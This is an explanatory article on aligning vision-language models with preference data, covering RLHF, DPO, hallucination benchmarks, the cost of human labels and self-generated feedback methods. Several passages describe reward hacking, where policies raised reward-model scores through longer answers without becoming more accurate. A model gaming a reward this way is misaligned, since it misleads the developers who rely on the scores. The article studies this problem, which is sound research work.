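# Scarce human preference data and self-generated feedback in aligning vision-language models

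## How preference comparisons train a vision-language model

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images or video as well as text and answers in text. Researchers also call it an LVLM, an MLLM or an LMM. These models can describe photographs, read charts and answer questions about scanned documents, but they sometimes describe things that are not in the image. To reduce these errors and make answers more useful, developers often end training with comparisons, each of which pairs two answers to the same question about the same image and labels the better one. Training then makes answers like the better one more probable. Labels from people are slow and costly to collect, so researchers have begun to have models generate the answers, the labels or both, then train on the results and repeat the process.

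### Three parts, trained in stages

Most open vision-language models consist of an image encoder, a connector and a language model. The encoder divides the picture into patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that summarises its content. The connector, usually a small neural network, converts those vectors into the format the language model uses for words. The language model processes the converted patches and the question as one sequence and generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

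LLaVA, the starting point for much of the later research on self-generated feedback, has a single matrix as its connector. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, chose this simple design so they could run experiments on the training data quickly. The newer models in the Qwen team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) have the same three parts, but their connector is a two-layer network that merges each two-by-two block of patch vectors into one token. The parts can differ greatly in size. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, used a connector of 50 million parameters to join an encoder of 400 million to GLM-5.2, a text-only language model of 743 billion, and trained only the connector.

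Training usually starts with pre-training on captioned images, from which the connector learns to produce vectors that the language model can use. For LLaVA, Liu and colleagues updated only the connector at this stage, using 595,000 image-caption pairs. In instruction tuning, which comes next, the model learns to imitate good answers to questions and requests. Liu and colleagues updated the connector and the language model together on 158,000 examples, which a text-only version of OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote from captions and object coordinates, without access to the images. Qwen3-VL's training is longer. It uses 67 billion tokens to train the connector alone and about 2.1 trillion to train all parts together, followed by fine-tuning on worked reasoning, distillation from stronger models and reinforcement learning.

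When developers use preference training, it comes after instruction tuning. Each instruction example gives the model one answer to imitate, while each preference example gives it two answers, and the model learns from the difference between them. Nguyen, Wilson and Dalins (2025), in *Aligning Large Vision-Language Models by Deep Reinforcement Learning and Direct Preference Optimization*, see this as mainly useful for questions with several valid answers. Preference training was optional for some years, and Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference*, observed that most multimodal models of the time stopped at instruction tuning.

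### Why the picture can lose to the text

The language model has learned from text which words tend to occur together, and it keeps those expectations after an encoder is added. Lee and colleagues tested GLM-5.2 with and without images. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of university-level multiple-choice questions about images, it answered 56.8% correctly with the images and 42.3% without them, where guessing would give about 12%. On the related MMMU benchmark, images raised accuracy on the accounting questions from 36.7% to 56.7% but did not improve it on the art questions. GLM-5.2 is an extreme case, since its language model never trained on images, and a model whose parts trained together may rely less on text. Still, a good score on questions about images is weaker evidence that a model uses the images than it seems.

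A lucky guess from the text does no harm in a multiple-choice test, but the same habit produces false statements when a model describes an image. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) discusses the caption "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork", for a picture with no fork. A model given only the picture predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, while the top prediction of a model given only the preceding words was a fork. Among the captioning systems compared in the paper, those that invented more objects also tended to make the errors one would expect from the words-only model.

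The problem persisted in larger models. In an example from *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023), LLaVA was asked the gender of the person riding a motorcycle and replied that the rider was a woman, although the motorcycle was parked and nobody was on it. Sun and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning encourages such answers because whoever writes the example answers does not know how much the model can make out in an image, so the model learns to speculate about details it cannot detect. Their conjecture is plausible, and it suggests why imitating example answers may not be enough on its own.

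### Preference pairs and the reward model

A preference pair consists of an image $I$, a prompt $x$ and two answers, the chosen one $y_w$ and the rejected one $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "winner" and "loser"). For the motorcycle question, a careful labeller would choose "Nobody is riding it" and reject "A woman". Sun and colleagues sampled answers from their own instruction-tuned model for 10,000 conversations about images. They told crowdworkers to pick the answer with fewer hallucinations, and the more helpful one if neither had any.

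The rejected answers seem to matter. In a preliminary test, Sun and colleagues used their reward model to filter poor examples out of LLaVA's instruction data and retrained on the rest, but hallucination scores hardly changed. They attribute this to the lack of negative examples, but say the reward model may also have been too weak a filter.

A reward model takes an image, a prompt and an answer and returns a single score, $r$. To learn such scores from comparisons, researchers need a rule that connects the two. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model:

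$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid I,x)=\frac{e^{r(I,x,y_w)}}{e^{r(I,x,y_w)}+e^{r(I,x,y_l)}}=\sigma\big(r(I,x,y_w)-r(I,x,y_l)\big)$$

The left side is the probability that a labeller prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$. The logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Only the difference counts, so adding ten points to both scores changes nothing. Training minimises the loss

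$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi)=-\mathbb{E}_{(I,x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(I,x,y_w)-r_\phi(I,x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's parameters, $\mathcal{D}$ for the collection of pairs and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over it. The loss is small when the chosen answers score well above the rejected ones.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then uses the scores to train the vision-language model itself. In this setting the model goes by the name of policy, written $\pi_\theta(y\mid I,x)$: the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives answer $y$. The objective is

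$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(I,x)\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(I,x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid I,x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid I,x)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ supplies only images and prompts, and the policy generates the answers. The first term is the average score of those answers. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a fixed copy of the policy from before preference training. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own answers, and it is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those it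 was trained on, and without the penalty the policy may collapse to a few high-scoring answers.

The penalty limits but does not rule out reward hacking, which means raising the score without improving what it was meant to measure. When Sun and colleagues applied ordinary RLHF to a 7-billion-parameter model, its score for general answer quality on LLaVA-Bench rose from 86.3 to 93.4, but its score on their hallucination test, MMHal-Bench, stayed at 1.8 on a scale from 0 to 6. They attribute this to longer answers, which the reward model scored higher even though they were no more accurate. In a second version, the reward model also received human-written facts about the image, and the policy was penalized for wrong choices and for length. This version scored 94.1 on LLaVA-Bench and 2.1 on MMHal-Bench. Because several things changed at once, the comparison does not show which of them helped.

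### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the RLHF objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid I,x)=\frac{1}{Z(I,x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid I,x)\,e^{r(I,x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy $\pi^*$ takes the reference model's probabilities, raises those of high-reward answers, and divides by $Z$ so that everything sums to one. Solving for the reward gives

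$$r(I,x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid I,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid I,x)}+\beta\log Z(I,x)$$

Nobody can practically compute $Z$, which is a sum over all possible answers. But it is the same for both answers in a pair, and the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, so $Z$ cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself (Rafailov and colleagues wrote it for text; the version for images just adds $I$):

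$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big(\rho_\theta(y_w)-\rho_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big)\Big]$$

Here $\rho_\theta(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid I,x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid I,x)$ is the log-ratio of an answer. It is positive when the policy gives the answer a higher probability than the reference model does, and negative when the policy gives it a lower one.

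Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, and that after some training the log-ratio is +0.5 for the chosen answer and −0.5 for the rejected one. The policy now gives the chosen answer about 1.65 times the probability that the reference model gives it, and the rejected answer about 0.61 times. The margin inside $\sigma$ is $0.1\times(0.5-(-0.5))=0.1$. Since $\sigma(0.1)\approx 0.525$, the loss is $-\log 0.525\approx 0.644$. This is only slightly below the loss at the start of training, which is $\log 2\approx 0.693$ because the policy and the reference model are identical and both log-ratios are zero. Each pair changes the parameters less as its margin grows, so most of the training goes to pairs that the policy still orders wrongly.

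The formula has two weaknesses. First, log-ratios of −0.5 and −1.5 would give the same margin and therefore the same loss, even though the chosen answer has become less probable than before. Second, both answers share the same image, so the policy can lower the loss by learning which wording tends to be preferred while making little use of the image. Yu and colleagues describe a variant, mDPO, that adds one term to address each problem.

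Their overview also lists fifteen methods that use the DPO loss unchanged. Any difference in results among these methods must come from the starting model, the training schedule or, most relevant here, the preference pairs.

### Counting what is not in the picture

A hallucination, in this field, is a statement in an answer that the image does not support. The oldest common measure of it is CHAIR, which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced for objects in captions:

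$$\text{CHAIR-I}=\frac{\text{hallucinated object mentions}}{\text{all object mentions}}\qquad\text{CHAIR-S}=\frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

CHAIR-I is the share of object mentions that are false, and CHAIR-S is the share of captions that contain a false mention. Lower is better for both. In an invented example, a photograph shows a dog, a frisbee and a man but no bench, and the caption reads "A dog catches a frisbee while a man watches from a bench". One of the four objects mentioned is false, so CHAIR-I is 1/4, and the only caption contains an error, so CHAIR-S is 1. Adding a second, correct caption, "A dog runs with a frisbee", lowers CHAIR-I to 1/6 and CHAIR-S to 1/2.

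The measure covers 80 kinds of object from COCO, a large collection of annotated photographs, and uses a list of synonyms to map words such as "player" to "person". It ignores other errors, such as a wrong colour or a wrong number of dogs. A model can also improve its score by writing less, so *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) also reports recall, the share of the objects present that the caption mentions. A long caption has more chances to contain at least one error. Rohrbach and colleagues scored short captions, whereas *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) asks for detailed descriptions of up to 512 tokens. CHAIR-S figures from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the prompt and length limit match.

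Four benchmarks are common in research on preference training. Object HalBench applies the idea of CHAIR to detailed descriptions, and measures how many answers contain a hallucination and how many object mentions are hallucinated. MMHal-Bench measures hallucination in answers to 96 open questions, with GPT-4 grading each answer against a human-written one. POPE tests whether a model correctly answers yes/no questions about whether a certain object is in the image. AMBER measures errors about objects, their attributes and their relations, both in free descriptions and in answers to yes/no questions.

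None of these benchmarks is a complete test. Sun and colleagues, who made MMHal-Bench, warn that short or evasive answers can score well on it. They also found that a model's yes/no answers sometimes contradict its detailed descriptions, which limits what POPE can show. POPE also leaves fairly little room for improvement now, since models trained from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL in *From Seeing to Thinking* (2026) reach about 88%.

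### Whose preference is it?

The formulas are the same whoever picks the better answer, but the results can differ. Nguyen and colleagues call human feedback the gold standard, particularly for subjective or open-ended tasks, while noting that annotators disagree and have biases. AI feedback, the general name for labels from a model, covers three different situations. A judge (any model that compares or grades answers) that is much stronger than the policy can pass on knowledge the policy lacks, and the policy then partly becomes a copy of it. A judge of equal strength has no extra knowledge to pass on, but it may make different mistakes. If the policy is its own judge, the same misreading of the image can lead it both to give a wrong answer and to label that answer as better.

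Papers often call their methods "self-improving" or "self-rewarding" without specifying which of these situations applies. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement in Multimodal Large Language Models*, reserve the term "self-improvement" for methods that change the model through training, rather than ones that only revise an answer. They place these methods on a spectrum of six levels, according to who supplies and selects the data.

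| Level | Who does the work | Example in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | People collect and select all the data | Flamingo |
| L1 | The model writes answers and people choose among them | RLHF-V |
| L2 | Other models supply the data | LLaVA |
| L3 | The model collects its own data but uses outside tools or checkers | CSR |
| L4 | The model runs the whole loop, on images from existing datasets | RLAIF-V with self-reward |
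| L5 | The model produces and selects both images and text | SUDER, UniRL |

RLAIF-V is in the L4 row only "with self-reward" because it reaches that level only when the model does its own scoring. The same method can therefore be at different levels depending on the judge. L2 is a broad category, which Deng and colleagues call "peer improvement", but their example is LLaVA, whose data came from GPT-4, a far stronger model in language. It makes sense to separate equal models from stronger ones when judging how much outside help a method had.

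The levels also don't account for how the model was trained before the loop began. Deng and colleagues report that the usual starting models are versions of LLaVA-1.5, a successor to LLaVA whose instruction data, like LLaVA's, included examples from GPT-4. A method can therefore count as L4 because it uses only the model's own answers and labels, even though that model learned to answer questions about images partly from a stronger one.

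## What human preference labels cost and why they run short

Few vision-language datasets have preference labels from people. Yu and colleagues' overview of alignment methods lists 19 datasets that were public in early 2025, and names people as the annotators of only four. Those four contain about 147,000 labelled items, 120,000 of them in a single dataset. The largest machine-labelled dataset has 3.25 million.

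### Three human datasets

LLaVA-RLHF (2023) is the simplest of the four. Sun and colleagues paid $3,000 for its 10,000 comparisons, or $0.30 each. In each comparison, a crowdworker chose between two versions of the last answer in a conversation about an image, prioritizing fewer hallucinations over helpfulness.

In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023; not the team behind the overview) asked annotators for corrections instead. The annotators read an answer from a model named Muffin and rewrote only the parts that the image did not support. The corrected answer became the chosen one and the original the rejected one. The dataset has only 1,400 such pairs, but each has 2.65 corrected segments on average, or about 3,700 in total. Of these, 41% concern objects, 20% positions and 17% numbers.

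The largest human dataset, *MM-RLHF* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), is much broader. It samples about 30,000 questions from a pool of 10 million, covering photographs, charts, mathematics, video and safety. Large models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote the answers. More than 50 annotators then spent two months labeling them, and eight experts checked their work. The annotators scored every answer for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics, gave reasons, and ranked the answers to each question. They wrote a correct answer if all the existing ones were equally bad, and put errors into one if all were equally good. The rankings yielded over 120,000 pairs.

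| | LLaVA-RLHF | RLHF-V | MM-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 10,000 comparisons | 1,400 corrected answers | Over 120,000 pairs |
| Annotator's task | Pick the better of two answers | Rewrite the false parts of one answer | Score, rank and explain several answers |
| Source of the answers | The model in training | The model in training, with human corrections | Mostly much larger models |
| Reported cost | $3,000 | None given | Over 50 annotators for two months |
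| Result after training | MMHal-Bench score up from 1.8 to 2.1, with extra facts for the reward model | Answers with any hallucination down from 74.7% to 55.5% | Unsafe answers down from 40.2% to 13.9% |

Zhang and colleagues report annotation time but not price. Annotators spent more than eight minutes on average on each question with a long answer. The dataset has 9,575 such questions, about a third of the total, so they took at least 9,575 × 8 / 60 ≈ 1,280 hours. (The paper's appendix puts the average at six minutes, which would make it about 960 hours.) At an assumed wage of $15 an hour, 1,280 hours would cost about $19,000, six times what Sun and colleagues paid for their whole dataset.

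The difference per pair is smaller. The dataset has about four pairs per question, so eight minutes of work comes to two minutes, or $0.50, per pair. However, pairs from one ranking overlap. If an annotator ranks A above B and B above C, then A must rank above C, so the third pair adds nothing new.

For training, Zhang and colleagues used a variant of DPO in which $\beta$ depends on how clear the preference is:

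$$\beta(\delta)=\beta_0\,\big(1+w\,(1-e^{-k\delta})\big)$$

Here $\delta$ is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's, as given by a reward model trained on the same human labels. With the default settings ($\beta_0=0.1$ and $w=k=0.5$), $\beta$ is 0.1 when the scores are equal, about 0.13 when they differ by two points and never more than 0.15, so pairs with a clear preference count somewhat more than close ones.

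The gains were uneven. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-OneVision, the win rate against other models on WildVision, a benchmark of real user questions, rose from 15.2% to 37.2%, and the score on a test of reading text in images rose from 62.3% to 69.3%. Hallucination changed much less. CHAIR-S fell from 44.0 to 41.7, and the share of MMHal-Bench answers with a hallucination stayed at 38.5%, although the average MMHal-Bench score rose from 3.22 to 4.08. Since informative answers also raise that score, the model probably became more informative without making false statements less often. Results on high-resolution images got slightly worse, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the small number of such images in their data.

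### Why there are so few

Price is the most visible cause of the shortage, but it can't be the only one. At $0.30 a comparison, a well-funded laboratory could buy a million comparisons for $300,000.

Another cause is that people often can't tell which of two long answers is better. Suppose one description invents a chair and the other gets the time on a clock wrong. Yu and colleagues report that annotators usually disagree on such pairs, and blame this for the poor quality of earlier comparison data. Even a firm preference doesn't give the model the correct time. In *VLFeedback*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2024) measured how often people agree on the overall quality of two answers. The rate was 76% on 200 comparisons, where coin flips would give 50%, and 69% on another 200 with prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers.

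A third problem is that the labels cover too few skills. Both of the 2023 datasets target hallucination, and a model trained on one kind of label can get worse at other things. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen-VL-Chat, a 7-billion-parameter model, on the RLHF-V corrections, its MMHal-Bench score improved, but its scores fell on MM-Vet, which tests combinations of skills, and on the reasoning half of MME, a broad benchmark that also tests perception. Covering charts, medical scans, mathematics and video takes more labels and annotators who understand the material.

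Finally, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* that human labels become obsolete as models improve and new tasks appear. A preference label compares two particular answers, so once a model no longer makes the error in the rejected answer, it can learn little from the pair. One result in RLHF-V fits this explanation. The corrections were to Muffin's answers, and Muffin's overall hallucination rate fell by about 26% in relative terms. When Yu and colleagues applied their data and method to LLaVA, the rate fell by only 5.9%. The two models differ in other ways, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that labels lose some of their value when used to train a different model, including a newer one.

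### How much one label can teach

To explain why their small dataset worked, Yu and colleagues split the difference between a chosen and a rejected answer into three parts:

$$Y=Y_p+Y_s+Y_n$$

$Y_p$ is what people prefer, such as a correct count. $Y_s$ is a shallow bias, a feature that correlates with chosen answers but is not why people chose them. $Y_n$ is noise from the many ways of saying the same thing.

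In an invented example, the chosen answer is "A man holds two oranges" and the rejected one is "In this charming picture, we can see three oranges in a man's hands". The true preference is for the correct count. If chosen answers in the dataset tend to lack phrases like "charming picture", their absence is a shallow bias, and a model that learns it can raise its score without getting better at counting. The different word order is noise, which doesn't bias the model but means it needs more examples to learn the true preference. Correcting the rejected answer removes most of both problems because it changes only "three" to "two".

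In the DPO loss, an answer's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. Tokens before the first correction are the same in both answers and have the same context, so their log-ratios cancel when the loss subtracts one answer's total from the other's. Only the changed words, and later words in the sentence that depend on them, affect the loss.

Yu and colleagues also gave the corrected words extra weight. They replaced the log-probability of an answer with

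$$\frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{t\in u}\log p(y_t\mid I,x,y_{<t})+\gamma\sum_{t\in c}\log p(y_t\mid I,x,y_{<t})\Big],\qquad N=|u|+\gamma|c|$$

where $u$ is the set of unchanged tokens, $c$ the set of corrected ones and $\gamma=5$. In an answer of 60 tokens with five corrected, the corrected tokens make up 8% of the total without the weighting and 31% with it. The effect on the results was modest. In a human evaluation of 146 answers, 55.5% contained a hallucination after training with the weighting and 57.5% after training with ordinary DPO. Most of the benefit must therefore come from somewhere other than the new loss.

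RLHF-V was trained on 1,400 human corrections and LLaVA-RLHF on 10,000 human comparisons. On Object HalBench, 12.2% of RLHF-V's answers contained a hallucinated object, against 38.1% of LLaVA-RLHF's. But the models also differ in image encoder, language model and earlier training, so the whole gap can't be credited to the labels. In a fairer test, Yu and colleagues trained Muffin on 2,200 of the LLaVA-RLHF comparisons. Training it on 200 of their own corrections gave about the same hallucination rate.

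That is a ratio of eleven to one, but some of the advantage may come from a better match between the data and the model, since the corrections were to Muffin's own answers and the comparisons were between answers from another model. Correcting an answer also surely takes longer than choosing between two, though Yu and colleagues don't report how much longer. At $0.30 a comparison, 2,200 comparisons cost $660, so 200 corrections would be cheaper only if each cost less than $3.30.

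Another kind of human label also contributed to the full result. Before preference training, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Muffin on VQAv2, an older dataset of short human answers to questions about images. This alone reduced the overall hallucination rate from 74.7% to 65.1%, half of the eventual fall. The share of answers with wrong numbers fell from 26.0% to 17.1%, but the share with invented objects went from 33.6% to 34.3% and fell only with the corrections, to 21.9%.

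The number of labels is a poor measure of how much human feedback a dataset contains. A choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information, however long the answers are, whereas a correction marks the false words and supplies true ones. For the same budget, asking annotators better questions may yield more information than hiring more annotators.

### When the reward model misses the error

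A reward model is meant to make up for scarce labels by learning from a few thousand comparisons and then scoring any number of new answers. In LLaVA-RLHF, Sun and colleagues trained one on their 10,000 comparisons and used it to score answers to 72,000 prompts.

The reward hacking that followed came largely from the reward model's poor grasp of images, which it inherited from the instruction-tuned vision-language model it was initialized from. It often failed to detect invented details in an answer, and still scored the longer answer as more helpful. A larger reward model did not solve this. When Sun and colleagues replaced their 7-billion-parameter reward model with a 13-billion-parameter one, the policy's LLaVA-Bench score rose from 87.8 to 93.4, but its MMHal-Bench score did not change.

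For text-only models, the usual remedy was to keep collecting human comparisons of the policy's latest answers. Sun and colleagues thought this too costly and doubted that more comparisons would improve the reward model's visual perception. Instead, they gave the reward model human-written text alongside the image and the answer, both while it learned from the comparisons and while it scored the policy. For photographs from COCO, the text was five captions. For questions from A-OKVQA, a dataset that requires general knowledge, it was three explanations of the correct answer. If an answer mentions a dog where all five captions describe a cat, the error is then easy to catch from the text alone.

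The penalties for wrong answers and for length were separate from the reward model's score. The wrong-answer penalty applied only to yes-or-no and multiple-choice prompts with known answers. The full set of fixes improved results on MMHal-Bench but lowered the POPE score from 82.7 to 81.5.

This remedy reduces the need for new human labels by reusing captions, explanations and correct answers that people wrote years earlier for other purposes. It can't help with images that nobody has described. Five short captions also leave out most of what is in a photograph, so a false claim about the colour of a curtain would probably go undetected.

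### Labels from a stronger model

The first large-scale substitute for human labels came from a stronger proprietary model. To build VLFeedback, Li and colleagues collected 82,400 questions and gave each one to at least four models from a pool of twelve. GPT-4V, OpenAI's version of GPT-4 with image input, rated every answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics. The researchers averaged the three ratings to decide which answer in each pair was better and dropped ties, which left 399,400 pairs.

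A question with four answers cost about $0.004, so the whole dataset cost around $330. That is 75 times less per question than Sun and colleagues paid for a single comparison. (Li and colleagues give the ratio as 45, but the human price they list, $0.50, would make it 125.)

They then trained Qwen-VL-Chat on the pairs with DPO and named the result Silkie. Its MME score rose from 1439.1 to 1539.6 for perception and from 362.5 to 397.1 for reasoning, and its MM-Vet score from 45.7 to 49.9. Its MMHal-Bench score rose from 2.89 to 3.02, even though its answers were slightly longer. Safety did not improve noticeably, probably because only 2.6% of the questions were about it. When Li and colleagues trained on those 2,100 questions alone, the average safety score rose from 5.71 to 7.19.

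In the first of two tests comparing GPT-4V's labels with human ones, GPT-4V agreed with people on 76% of 200 comparisons, as often as people agreed with each other. Li and colleagues conclude that it is a reliable substitute for human annotators. That may be too generous, because GPT-4V could match this rate and still make different kinds of errors. The mistakes of many annotators partly cancel out over a large dataset, but a single judge that consistently favors long answers, for example, repeats the same mistake thousands of times, adding what RLHF-V calls shallow bias.

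The second test used equal numbers of labels. Li and colleagues trained Qwen-VL-Chat on 1,400 pairs from VLFeedback, each made up of the best and worst answers to a question, and compared the result with training on the 1,400 RLHF-V corrections. GPT-4V's labels gave better results on MME perception and MM-Vet but barely changed the MMHal-Bench score. The human corrections improved the MMHal-Bench score but hurt two of the others. This doesn't establish that AI labels are better, because the two datasets also differ in their questions, answers and kind of label. The test mostly shows that each dataset improves what it covers.

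Qwen-VL-Chat's performance hardly changed when it was trained on less than a fifth of VLFeedback, or about 16,500 questions. With exactly a fifth, its MM-Vet score was 45.1, slightly lower than before training. The score rose to 49.9 with the full dataset and showed no sign of levelling off. Li and colleagues see the initial lack of improvement as a minor obstacle because the labels are so cheap. It would be a serious obstacle with human labels, since few human-labelled datasets are large enough to get past it.

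The main objection to this approach is that it copies the teacher, GPT-4V. GPT-4V also wrote some of the answers in the pool and rated its own 4.70 on average, compared with 3.95 for the next-best model. Its answers may well have been better, but a preference for its own style would also produce higher ratings. Silkie may therefore have learned from GPT-4V's writing as well as its judgement.

When Li and colleagues ignored the ratings and always chose GPT-4V's answer, the MME perception score fell to 1210.0, well below the untrained model's 1439.1, partly because the model began to give detailed answers where the benchmark required a fixed format. Always choosing the longest answer gave 1333.5. The ratings evidently reflected more than a preference for GPT-4V's answers or for long ones.

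Simply imitating a stronger model can also increase hallucination. After Yu and colleagues fine-tuned their model on 1,200 detailed image descriptions by GPT-4V, it mentioned 1.8 times as many objects, and the share of its answers with a hallucination rose from 55.5% to 75.3%. The model had learned to write descriptions as detailed as GPT-4V's, but it couldn't perceive images in that much detail.

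Preference labels avoid some of this, but they still pass on the teacher's errors. In one VLFeedback example, GPT-4V found no white-framed clock on a wall and marked down the answer that mentioned it, although all the human annotators could see the clock. In the human evaluation by Yu and colleagues, 45.9% of GPT-4V's own answers contained hallucinations. A larger dataset from the same judge would not remove such errors.

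### Whether people still judge better

Zhang and colleagues built MM-RLHF because they believed that models could not yet replace human annotators. Their most convincing examples are faulty questions. One asks for the length of a side in a geometric figure but doesn't give enough information to work it out. Two models answered anyway, and GPT-4o, acting as the judge, ranked one of these wrong answers first. The human annotators pointed out that the question had no solution. Another question asked about something that was not in the image, and GPT-4o again favoured an answer that assumed it was there.

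Their numbers are weaker evidence. On 170 pairs from the dataset, GPT-4o picked the same answer as the annotators 74% of the time. The rate was 56% for questions with short answers, 69% for multiple-choice questions, and 95% for long answers, which took people eight minutes each. These figures are rough because each category had only ten questions. Using them to measure accuracy also assumes that the annotators were always right. In the test by Li and colleagues, people agreed with each other only 76% of the time, so 74% might be close to what a second person would have scored. But the two studies used different questions and annotators, and Zhang and colleagues had experts check the labels.

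Zhang and colleagues also compared human labels with a form of self-training. They had LLaVA-OneVision generate eight answers to each question, ranked the answers with various reward models, and trained it on the resulting pairs. Better reward models helped a little, but the results remained far behind those from the human dataset. They conclude that broad self-improvement was not yet realistic for small models. On hard multiple-choice questions, all eight answers were sometimes wrong, so there was no good answer to choose. The available reward models had also trained mostly on everyday photographs and conversations, and were poor at ranking answers about charts and mathematics.

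Both explanations are reasonable, but the experiment doesn't isolate the value of human judgement. In the human dataset, much larger models wrote most of the answers, so the small model had better answers to learn from as well as better labels. A cleaner test would have had people rank the small model's own eight answers.

By October 2025, Lin and colleagues had trained an 11-billion-parameter judge without any human preference labels. On VL-RewardBench, which tests how well models judge pairs of answers, its accuracy rose from 38.3% to 53.8%, level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 53.6% but behind GPT-4o at 62.4%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its results reveal little about what current models can do. On a second benchmark, Multimodal RewardBench, the trained judge reached only 53.9%, against 72.1% for Claude. Both benchmarks take some of their correct answers from human annotators, so researchers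 who aim to do without human labels still need some to measure their progress.

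## Producing pairs of answers for the model to learn from

The labels described so far come from comparing answers or correcting them. Several methods from 2024 skip that step by controlling how the two answers are generated. If a model describes a photograph and then describes a noisy copy of it, the first description is more likely to be accurate, so nobody has to read either one to label the pair. Such pairs take very little work to produce, but the label assumes the usual outcome and can be wrong for any particular pair.

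### Altering the image

*Self-Supervised Visual Preference Alignment* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduces SeVa, the simplest of these methods. The model answers a question about an image, then answers the same question about an altered copy. SeVa labels the first answer as chosen and the second as rejected, dropping the pair if they are identical. It then trains the model on the remaining pairs with ordinary DPO, using the original image for both answers.

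Zhu and colleagues took 16,000 image-question pairs from LLaVA-1.5's instruction data, mostly about text in photographs and on book covers, and ignored the answers that came with them. The model answered each question with the original image and again with an altered version, usually one with random noise added. The two answers were the same about half the time, and discarding those cases left about 8,000 pairs of answers. Training the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 on these pairs took 0.7 hours on eight GPUs and raised its MM-Vet score from 30.5 to 37.2. The 13-billion-parameter version rose from 35.4 to 41.0. When the researchers instead trained the smaller model further on 132,000 of its instruction examples, answers included, its score reached only 33.9.

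These gains may overstate how much the model's vision improved. GPT-4 grades MM-Vet, and SeVa made the model's answers longer, which can sway a judge. Changes were small on benchmarks with fixed answers. POPE rose from 85.9 to 86.7, while GQA, a set of questions about objects and their positions, fell from 62.0 to 60.7. The paper includes an example that illustrates the risk of longer answers, in which the original 13-billion-parameter model described a film still as showing two men in suits. After SeVa training, the model identified the film as *Casablanca* and named Sydney Greenstreet as the actor playing Victor Laszlo. Zhu and colleagues present this answer as detailed and accurate, but Paul Henreid played Laszlo.

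SeVa also had some hidden supervision, because LLaVA-1.5's instruction tuning had included correct answers to these same questions. The model's chosen answers were therefore probably more accurate than they would be for unfamiliar images.

### Writing errors into correct answers

*Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning* (Zhou, Cui and colleagues, 2024) introduces POVID, a method that generates only the rejected answers. The chosen answers are 17,000 examples from LLaVA's instruction data, which are assumed to be correct. GPT-4V rewrites each one to include plausible errors, such as an object that often appears in similar scenes, a wrong relation between objects or a wrong colour. For an image of two men in a small boat with a television on board, GPT-4V adds fishing poles to the description. For questions that need reasoning, it corrupts the reasoning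 and changes the conclusion only if the new errors require it.

These are GPT-4V's ideas of plausible errors, and the model in training might never make them. POVID therefore adds a second kind of rejected answer, which it generates from a noisy image during training. At each position $i$, the model sees the noisy image $\tilde I$ and the correct answer up to that point, and its most probable next token goes into the rejected answer:

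$$y_{l,i}=\arg\max_{v}\;\pi_\theta\big(v\mid \tilde I,x,y_{w,<i}\big)$$

In the paper's example, the picture shows a knife and a plate. After the words "there are knife and", noise makes "fork" more probable than "plate", because knives and forks often occur together in text. With too much noise, the most probable word becomes "pixel". The model predicts each word from the correct preceding words, so most of the rejected answer matches the chosen one. The answers differ where the model relies on patterns in text.

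Training the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 with both kinds of rejected answer lowered its CHAIR-S score from 66.8 to 31.8. Using only GPT-4V's errors lowered it to 39.6, and using only the noisy images lowered it to 50.4. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same model with DPO on the human corrections from RLHF-V, the score was 44.6.

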